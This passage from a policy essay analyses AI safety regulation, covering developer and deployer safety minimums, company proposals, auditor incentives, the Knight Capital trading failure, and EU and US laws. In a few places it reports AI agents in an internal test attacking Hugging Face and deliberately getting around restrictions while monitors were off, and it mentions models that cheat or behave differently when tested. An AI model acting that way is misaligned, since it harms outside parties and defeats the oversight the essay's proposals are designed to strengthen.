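| 0.6 from the developer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the deployer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

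With these numbers, the law backfires if the minimum for the deployer lies between 0.75 and 1.0. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer but reduces the deployer's profit, which reaches zero at 1.2.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will reduce safety however the two firms divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. The danger is smaller when the deployer gets a larger share. If the developer takes only a fifth of the revenue, safety can't fall below 0.9 in this example. But if each of the deployer's contributions to safety costs ten times as much, the market provides safety of 0.55 without a law, and a weak law can reduce this to about 0.32.

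In the last row of the table, minimums for both firms raise safety to 1.2 and each firm's profit to 0.84. The firms could not reliably achieve this with a promise, because once the developer has contributed its 0.6, the deployer can cut its own share to 0.5 and earn 0.85. Each firm should be willing to pay up to 0.09 for a law that prevents this, which may help explain why AI companies ask for regulation. The firms would favour higher minimums until safety reached 2.0, where each earns 1.0, but they would resist any further increase, even if the public needed it.

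Laufer and colleagues also simulate one developer with three deployers in different fields. A minimum safety standard for the deployers alone makes the products less safe in two of the three fields. A minimum for the developer alone makes all three slightly safer. Minimums for both keep that improvement and also raise the safety of the worst product.

These results depend on the assumption that safety earns revenue. This is plausible for a purchasing agent that doesn't pay forged invoices, which is worth more to the furniture maker, but not for the containment of an internal test, which no customer pays for. If safety earned nothing, neither firm would provide any without a law, so a legal minimum couldn't backfire, but it would reduce both firms' profits. They also depend on both firms obeying the law and on the deployer being able to make up for whatever safety the developer leaves out.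 The deployer can't always do that, since the furniture maker can add a spending cap but can't retrain an AI model that has learned to cheat.

Legislators should be wary of a mild rule that applies only to the users of AI, because if developers already do most of the safety work, the rule may give them an excuse to do less.

### What the companies propose

The leading companies' proposals put the duties on developers. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should treat the most advanced models somewhat like aircraft, which must pass technical inspections. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if the model posed an unacceptable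 risk in one of these areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

In November, Anthropic's CEO went further than he had in June. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The biggest change is that developers' duties would begin before release. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and authorities could halt either activity (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*).

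This change matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. Under the June proposal, officials would have received a report of the attack but could not have stopped the test by blocking a release. Under the November principles, OpenAI would have needed an assessment of the models before using them internally. The assessment might have led somebody to ask why the company's chain-of-thought monitors were not running.

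The speed limit concerns AI that builds its own successor without human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Diario TI notes that safety work would be exempt. If a developer produced such a model every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of that time, making it a far stronger measure than the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

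The last principle would bar a developer from training or deploying a model beyond a given level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This resembles OpenAI's proposal of the same day, with a government agency to enforce it.

OpenAI's September call for national rules shares much with Anthropic's proposals. Lehane asks for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of how far AI has begun to improve itself. He considers monitoring the most urgent place to start and wants the law to require it. He would also require developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models breach, including during development or testing. That rule closely fits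 the July attack, but it helps the victim only after the developer has noticed what its agents did.

| Proposal | Firms it binds | Main duties | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Third-party tests, security for model weights, incident reports | Government can block or reverse a release |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The "handful" of laboratories with the most capable systems | Common tests, independent assessment, monitoring, incident reports | Shared rules on when to slow or stop, but no named authority |
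| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Risk assessments before training and internal use, audits, embedded evaluators, a 60–90 day wait | Government can block release, training or internal use |
| *Be It Enacted* | Developers with high research spending or many users | Publish their approach to safety and their models' intended behaviour | None |

None of these proposals would bind the furniture maker, whose agent can still pay a fraudster even if its developer has passed every test. They match the table row in which only the developer must meet a minimum standard, where safety improves but the deployer does no more than before. Starting with developers is reasonable if the worst risks come from a few laboratories, but it does not cover the use of agents with wide access at ordinary companies. A small set of duties for deployers could cover that.

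Amodei also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Zvi agrees on both points. Liability after compliance is especially important because a firm that knows of a danger the regulator missed should not be able to ignore it just because it passed the required test.

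### Private regulators under public licence

Government agencies may struggle to hire people who understand the newest models. To address this, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private companies to regulate AI firms. Each AI firm would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcomes, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

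Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, includes this arrangement in its June proposal as an alternative to testing by a government agency. The California bill SB 813, which Lehane endorsed in September, would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. The bill is close to the licensing half of the arrangement but would not require every firm to buy oversight.

The scheme is attractive mainly because a private regulator can change its methods without waiting for a new law. But the government still has to measure outcomes to know which regulators deserve a licence. As with any other outcome rule, this is hard when disasters are rare, because a regulator that has prevented a catastrophe may look no different from one that has been lucky.

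A private regulator also depends more on each client when it has few of them. If one client left for a more lenient competitor, a regulator with 2,000 deployers as clients would lose little income, but one with six frontier laboratories could lose a sixth of it, which gives each laboratory a great deal of influence over the regulator. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for purchasing agents and similar products than for frontier laboratories, where the government would do better to run the tests itself or assign the tester.

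### Whether the rules would protect the largest firms

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House accuse AI companies of seeking rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller rivals' costs. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

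In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. He supported this with a study of the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set lower limits where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so faced more competition from trucks. The limits therefore protected railways, though they could also be presented as a way to protect roads.

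AI rules could work the same way if they impose large fixed costs. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million pays 10%. The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Lehane says that federal requirements should not apply to start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He also says the requirements should not become a way to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

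Exempting small developers can discourage them from growing. Suppose the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, compliance costs $5 million, and a developer just below the threshold keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar it earns. It would need another $25 million in revenue to pay for compliance, so growing to anything between $500 million and $525 million would leave it worse off than staying below the threshold. Phasing in the duties as revenue rises would reduce this problem.

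More seriously, an exemption for small firms may release those that liability deters least, the ones with few assets. A start-up that can build a dangerous system cheaply, for instance by adapting an open model, should not escape the law just because it is small. A trigger based on capability or access could cover such firms, and the government could pay for their tests so that the requirement doesn't drive them out of business.

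A limit on speed raises a different worry, that it could have the same effects as a private agreement to slow down. Such an agreement between two companies might be a cartel, but Congress can lawfully impose the same slowdown on them. Their customers would wait just as long for better products, and the companies might welcome the slower pace just as much. Thompson (2026) observes in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call to slow down may be sincere and still be strategically useful to the leading laboratories.

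Whether a waiting period protects the leading developer depends on what triggers it. If the wait applies only to a model much better than anything else in the industry, it slows the leader and lets others catch up. If it applies to any model much better than its developer's previous one, laboratories trying to catch up must also wait, and the leader keeps its lead.

Lehane responds to the charge of entrenchment by arguing that the largest laboratories already make their own rules, and that public standards would reduce their power. This is a fair point about who makes the rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint about costs. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, critics also fear that regulation would give established companies more influence over the industry's standards. Exemptions don't solve that problem, because a company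 that is fully subject to the law can still persuade officials to adopt its own tests. If a test requires a particular company's software, or exempts models already on the market, legislators have good reason to suspect that the company helped write it.

A company's proposal can still be right even if the company benefits from it. Railways benefited from limits on truck weight, but heavy trucks do damage roads. A legislator can accept the case for testing and reject the details that help only the company that proposed them.

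### Whether early rules would fix the wrong practice

Regulators also face the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei describes in his June essay. A technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too widespread to control easily. He says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take or which tests would reveal it. A detailed law might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, with the aim of writing stricter rules once the evidence was clearer.

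Legislators in 2024 might well have required a person to approve every command from a programming agent. Anthropic's classifier later caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so companies under that law would have had to keep using the less effective method.

Hyperdimensional proposes that legislators wait longer. Its plan would block several kinds of state AI law for a three-year "learning period", leave the courts to deal with harm and require large developers to publish how they manage risk. This would avoid many bad rules, and the disclosures would be useful. But the courts can't make a firm pay damages greater than its assets, and three years is a long time in this field. METR estimated in autumn 2026, according to WPXI, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Blocking state laws would also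 prevent states from trying different rules and finding out which work.

The case for waiting depends mainly on how long a mistake would last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right measure prevents $60 million of harm a year, the wrong one prevents nothing, and each costs $20 million a year. A legislator can act now, with an even chance of choosing correctly, or wait a year and find out which measure works. Acting now gains $40 million in the first year if the choice is right and loses $20 million if it is wrong, for an expected gain of $10 million. After that, each year under the wrong rule costs $60 million compared with the right one. Because the chance of having chosen wrongly is one in two, the expected loss is $30 million a year, which cancels the first year's gain if correcting a mistake takes four extra months.

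Congress rarely corrects a law within four months, so it could write the duty to manage risk into the law and let an agency update the tests and thresholds, or it could write detailed requirements that expire unless renewed. If an agency can change the rules quickly, lobbyists can also push it into quick changes, so it should have to publish its reasons.

Incident reports and secure logs are worth requiring before anyone knows the best controls. They would help regulators learn which measures work, and they would still be useful if AI agents changed greatly within a year. A rule that a person must approve every action has neither advantage, and should wait until someone has shown that the approvals catch enough problems to justify the burden.

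## Enforcing the standard: detection, penalties and the precedent of automated trading

Whatever a standard requires, a firm that ignores it keeps the gain from skipping unless somebody finds out and makes it pay. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a gamble of this kind. If G is the gain from skipping, q the chance of detection and F the penalty, a firm that cares only about profit complies when

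q × F > G

In the two-firm example, a firm gains $23 million a year by skipping governance. If an agency detects one lapse in five, the penalty has to exceed $115 million (23/0.2) to outweigh that gain. A fine of $23 million would cost the firm only $4.6 million on average.

Better detection can replace a larger fine. If the agency caught half of all lapses, a penalty just above $46 million would be enough. But Becker noticed that inspectors cost money, while a fine only moves money from the firm to the treasury, so in theory the cheapest policy for a government is to inspect rarely and impose very large fines.

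That policy works poorly for AI firms. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $460 million, which a start-up with $20 million can't pay. Agencies also make mistakes. If an agency wrongly fines one careful firm in fifty, the condition becomes (q − 0.02) × F > G, because governing no longer removes the risk of a fine. With 20% detection, the required penalty rises only from $115 million to $128 million. With 5% detection, it rises from $460 million to $767 million, and careful firms would pay an average of $15 million a year in wrongful fines.

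Delay weakens fines just as it weakens liability. For a firm in a race, a fine that arrives two years late would have to rise from $115 million to $319 million to have the same deterrent effect.

### What suspension adds when the law caps fines

Legislators often cap fines. If the cap is $10 million, skipping governance is more profitable than adopting it, even when detection is certain. The power to take a firm's product off the market can provide the missing deterrent, because a firm that skips governance while its rival adopts it earns $103 million a year and loses that income for as long as the suspension lasts.

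| Chance of detection | Fine needed if there is no cap, $ millions | Suspension needed on top of a $10 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 26 months |
| 20% | 115 | 12 months |
| 50% | 46 | 4 months |
| 80% | 29 | 2 months |

A suspension automatically costs a large firm more than a small one, so nobody has to calculate the right amount. It also stops the harm, which a fine does not. In the example, each month of suspension prevents $5 million of harm to outsiders. If the suspension lasts until the firm passes a new test, the firm has a strong reason to fix the fault quickly.

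Officials may not dare to suspend a widely used agent. If five hundred manufacturers buy their materials through it, their factories could run short within days, and the firm that provides it knows this. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, doubt that a government could bar a company from a market where it is well established, and note that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced competition cases. They prefer extra checks that slow the offender while its rivals move ahead. An agency could also block only the firm's new releases, or cut the spending limits on its existing agents. These threats would be more credible because customers would keep a working product.

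### What each method of detection can reveal

The chance of detection depends on where officials look.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Missing plans, and risks the firm never considered | Whether anyone follows the plan |
| Tests | Dangerous abilities, and controls that fail when an inspector tries them | Behaviour that appears only in real use, or that changes when a model recognises a test |
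| Logs | What an agent did and who approved it | Systems the firm did not log |
| Incident reports | Failures nobody thought to test for | Incidents the firm hid or never noticed |
| Whistleblowers | Ignored warnings and false statements to officials | Faults the staff don't know about |
| Audits | Gaps between the documents and what people do | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Logs help enforcement only if inspectors can find the violations in them. Suppose the furniture maker's agent takes a million actions a year and 100 of them break the rules. An inspector who reads 1,000 entries at random has about a 10% chance of finding a violation. Reading 10,000 raises this to 63%. A program that scans every entry for known warning signs, such as payments just below the spending limit, would do much better, but it would find only the kinds of violation it was written to detect.

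Penalties also discourage firms from reporting incidents. If an incident exposes a lapse that carries a $115 million fine, a firm that reports it pays the full amount, while a firm that conceals it and has a one-in-five chance of being caught expects to pay $23 million. To encourage reporting, legislators can give a large discount to firms that report, or raise the total penalty for concealment above $575 million. American aviation uses the first approach. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. The discount for AI firms should likewise exclude recklessness, so that a firm can't neglect governance and then reduce its fine by reporting the incident.

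Staff often know about a problem before any official does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, 7%. An AI regulator should probably expect a similar pattern and pay for good tips.

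Combining weak detection methods can make them much more effective. If an audit would catch 20% of lapses, a search of the logs 20% and a whistleblower 15%, and the three work independently, together they would catch about 46%. The required penalty then falls from $115 million to about $50 million. The methods won't be fully independent in practice, since a manager who misleads the auditor may also tamper with the logs.

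### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much auditors favour the firms that hire them, using an experiment with more than 400 factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did.

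The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change had the most effect. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the quality of an AI company's monitoring. Still, it is hard to see why AI auditors would resist the kind of pressure that led factory auditors to report false readings.

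Bova and colleagues ask what a government should pay auditors for. They extend the racing model of Han and colleagues by adding private regulators, which in practice would act as auditors. A careful auditor spends 1 unit more than a lax one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one catches nobody. The government can offer the 1.2 units per company as a bounty, paid only to auditors who catch unsafe conduct. It can also use "vigilant incentives", which pay every auditor but take the payment back if the government discovers unsafe conduct that the auditor missed.

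| How companies behave | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: lax auditor | Vigilant: careful auditor | Vigilant: lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties seem efficient because the government pays only for results, but in the model they don't keep companies safe for long. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave, so a careful auditor deters the conduct it would be paid to catch. The auditor then stops investing in careful audits, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues add that auditors on a bounty may exaggerate what they find.

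Vigilant incentives fix this in the first row, where being careful earns 0.2 and being lax earns nothing. They don't work in the second row because, once companies are safe out of habit, a lax auditor keeps the whole payment. Auditors then become less careful, and some companies return to unsafe conduct. In the simulations, some auditors therefore remain lax even under the better scheme.

The model also assumes that the government finds every fault an auditor misses. If it found only one in five, a lax auditor would usually keep its money, and the payment would have to exceed 5 units instead of 1 to make careful auditing worthwhile. So the scheme needs officials who can check some companies themselves, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, a government that audits directly deters more unsafe conduct than private auditors with the same detection rate. They still favour the private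 market because it interferes less with risks they consider worth taking. But the main version of their model leaves out harm to people outside the industry, and they accept that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once that harm is large enough.

Buyers and officials also need to know how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, which will require methods that do not exist yet. A law that specifies a level would prevent a company from meeting its duty with the least demanding audit available. METR and Redwood's short inquiry at OpenAI is much closer to the lowest level than the highest.

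### How brokers came to sell access without checks

Regulators have already dealt with an industry in which automated systems acted in milliseconds and being careful made a firm slower than its competitors. To trade on an American stock exchange, an investor has to go through a broker, who is legally responsible for every order sent under its identifier. In the 2000s, some brokers began to let fast traders use that identifier to send orders straight to the exchange. In one version, called "naked" access, no one checked orders before they arrived, because checks take time and these customers competed over fractions of a millisecond.

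The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in American shares. It also notes that one broker, Lime Brokerage, gave a range of 10% to 38%, so the true share is uncertain. A faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes. In September 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by 93%.

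Some brokers refused to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous. The SEC worried that without a rule, they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway. This is the competitive deployment dilemma, though the SEC was making a prediction and did not name a broker that had given in to these pressures.

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires every broker with market access to run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that look like mistakes or would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC left the details to each broker, so long as the controls were "reasonably designed". In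 the terms of the previous section, the SEC combined a few prescribed controls with a management rule.

Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received supported the aim, but many disputed the cost. The SEC estimated that the technology would cost an average of about $51,000 initially and $47,000 a year after that. Three commenters gave figures between $500,000 and more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers already had nearly everything they needed.

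### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what happened to the firm on 1 August 2012, thirteen months after most of the rule took effect. The requirement for credit and capital limits took effect later, on 30 November 2011, because the SEC had granted an extension.

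Knight had written new software so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. The software reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 its programmers also moved the counter Power Peg used to check whether an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

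In late July a technician copied the new software to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no procedure requiring a check. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

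The eighth server then began to fill customers' orders without recording that it had filled them. From 212 small orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. While the system was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. By the time they stopped it, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

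### Why the rule did not stop it

The rule required a control that would have limited the damage. Knight collected unexplained trades in an account with a $2 million limit, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring screen depended on a person watching it, raised no alarms and did not display the limits. Senior staff saw the position growing but could not tell where it came from.

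Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it satisfied the rule. Its staff had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order router itself failed. The written description of the controls was still incomplete a year after the deadline. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that the rule required more. The SEC had expected a chief executive to spend about five hours on this duty in the first year. It had also predicted that many brokers would need few changes, and Knight's compliance department decided that Knight was one of them.

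Becker's condition can't explain this failure. Knight stood to lose its own money, and no fine could have added much to a loss of $460 million. A second technician could have checked the eighth server in minutes. Knight's managers didn't know the gap was there, so they weren't weighing a gain against a penalty. They had been warned in October 2011, when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. Knight fixed that fault without looking for others.

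An inspector could have found the problem in an afternoon by asking Knight to show its capital limit stopping an order, but no one did so in time. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule, so brokers had gone more than two years without seeing a firm punished for breaking it.

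The settlement also limited Knight's influence over its auditor. Knight had to pay an independent consultant to review its controls, but the SEC's staff could object to its choice and had to approve any dismissal. The consultant sent its report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. If Knight and the consultant could not agree on an alternative to a recommendation, Knight had to accept the original. The consultant could not do other work for Knight during the review or for two years afterwards. An AI law could copy these terms almost word for word, so that the developer would pay for its audit without controlling the result.

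### What the rule changed

Under the rule, brokers could still compete to run the fastest checks, but they could no longer win customers by having none. FINRA's *Market Access*, a guide from the body that oversees American brokers, describes such unchecked trading, known as naked access, as effectively prohibited. This part of the rule was fairly easy to enforce because a broker can't sell naked access without telling customers about it. Knight's faults, by contrast, attracted no customers, so nobody outside the firm had any reason to know of them.

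Some commenters had warned that checks would slow trading and make shares harder to buy and sell, and the SEC accepted that this might happen. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that trading became cheaper after credit and capital checks began in November 2011, even though the checks slowed orders and some of the fastest strategies left the market. The firms that post prices for others to trade at had more time to update them when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders, and competition forced them to pass the saving on. The speed that brokers had been selling was partly a way to take money from other investors, so the public lost little when it disappeared.

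This is good evidence that a safety check can slow an industry's fastest firms and still benefit its customers. It does not show how many accidents the checks prevented, which is hard to measure.

Enforcement has been steady but modest. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put fines in the rule's first decade at about $80 million, and complain that firms had to learn what it required from a patchwork of cases. Spread over the 1,375 brokers the SEC expected the rule to cover, that is about $5,800 each per year, far less than the $47,000 the SEC expected each to spend on technology. If only one broker in ten was breaking the rule, the figure for those brokers would be about $58,000, which might be enough to deter them. Yet FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still reports finding firms that lack reasonable limits on orders, capital and credit.

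### Where AI differs from share trading

A share order has a price and a size, so a computer can compare it with a limit almost instantly. A spending cap on the furniture maker's purchasing agent would work much like a broker's credit check. An agent that writes software or sends emails is harder to control this way, because no single number shows whether a message is fraudulent. A classifier can estimate the likelihood of fraud, but it will sometimes be wrong.

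Every share order also passes through a broker and carries that broker's identifier, which gives regulators one place to require checks and one firm to hold responsible. AI agents instead act through websites, payment systems, email and other people's agents. Banks and cloud companies could act as gatekeepers for part of this traffic, but no one sees all of it. A broker had to advertise naked access, but an AI developer can stop monitoring its internal tests and work faster without telling anyone why.

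OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on purpose, whereas Power Peg was a broken program that did nothing to avoid Knight's controls. A limit on such agents has to work even when they are looking for a way past it, so an inspector needs to try to get around the control as well as confirm that it exists.

Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost of its mistake, and a year later Knight had merged into another company. That gave other brokers a strong reason to look for similar faults in their own systems. When an AI company's agents harm people outside the company, its competitors may not see the same reason to check theirs, so a regulator would have to give them one by inspecting firms before they have an accident.

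## Judging the rules in force

The European and American laws in place in December 2026 mostly bind developers of very large models, and none of them is triggered by a system's autonomy. The American laws mainly require a developer to describe its precautions and then follow them. The furniture maker, whose agent can spend money, has almost no duties under any of these laws.

### The EU's AI Act

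Part of the AI Act covers listed "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

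None of this applies yet. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, on 24 July. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. It also added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual imagery and have little to do with autonomy.

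Even in 2028, these rules will not cover the purchasing agent, because buying oak is not a listed use, though they would cover the same agent if the furniture maker used it to rank job applicants. Article 14 also mostly concerns how a system is designed. A system with a stop button and a trained reviewer could well comply even if the reviewer, like Anthropic's testers, missed six out of seven dangerous commands.

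The Act's other relevant part covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them or order a model off the market. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on these duties and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. But developers that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can dispute.

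### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

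New York's original 2025 bill was stricter than the current law. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). After pressure from the technology industry, the governor approved a text that scaled back developers' duties (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). A later amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

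Illinois went further than California and New York. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit, which neither of the other states does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits and the duty to have a framework both start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger, and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). A compliance audit is a real improvement on self-reporting, but a developer that promised little can easily pass one.

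Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. A companion law sets up a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. California must certify the assessors by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audits begin, so Illinois developers may end up hiring them.

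*California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's site, also indicates roughly what such work costs. METR's inquiry at OpenAI was unpaid but used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI supplied the credits free, for a model from the same family as the attackers, which is an awkward arrangement for an independent inquiry. If a full audit costs more than $1 million, a developer in Illinois could save money by skipping it and paying the maximum fine for a first violation.

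### Congress and the state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, and none that overrides state laws on it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. An executive order that December directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

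Pressure against state AI laws has worked in some places without a federal statute. Utah's frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

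The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced in July. Its duties rise in tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model before release, and report critical incidents |
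| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pass a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

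The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals sensibly with lenient verifiers. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles the "vigilant incentives" that Bova and colleagues favour. However, developers would still choose their own verifiers, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

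The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers covering third-party audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require audits of AI that helps build its successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

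The trade group CCIA says a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is rather weak for frontier developers at the moment. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, and Utah's failed bill used the same thresholds. The complaint is stronger for deployers, who could face fifty different definitions of an AI product.

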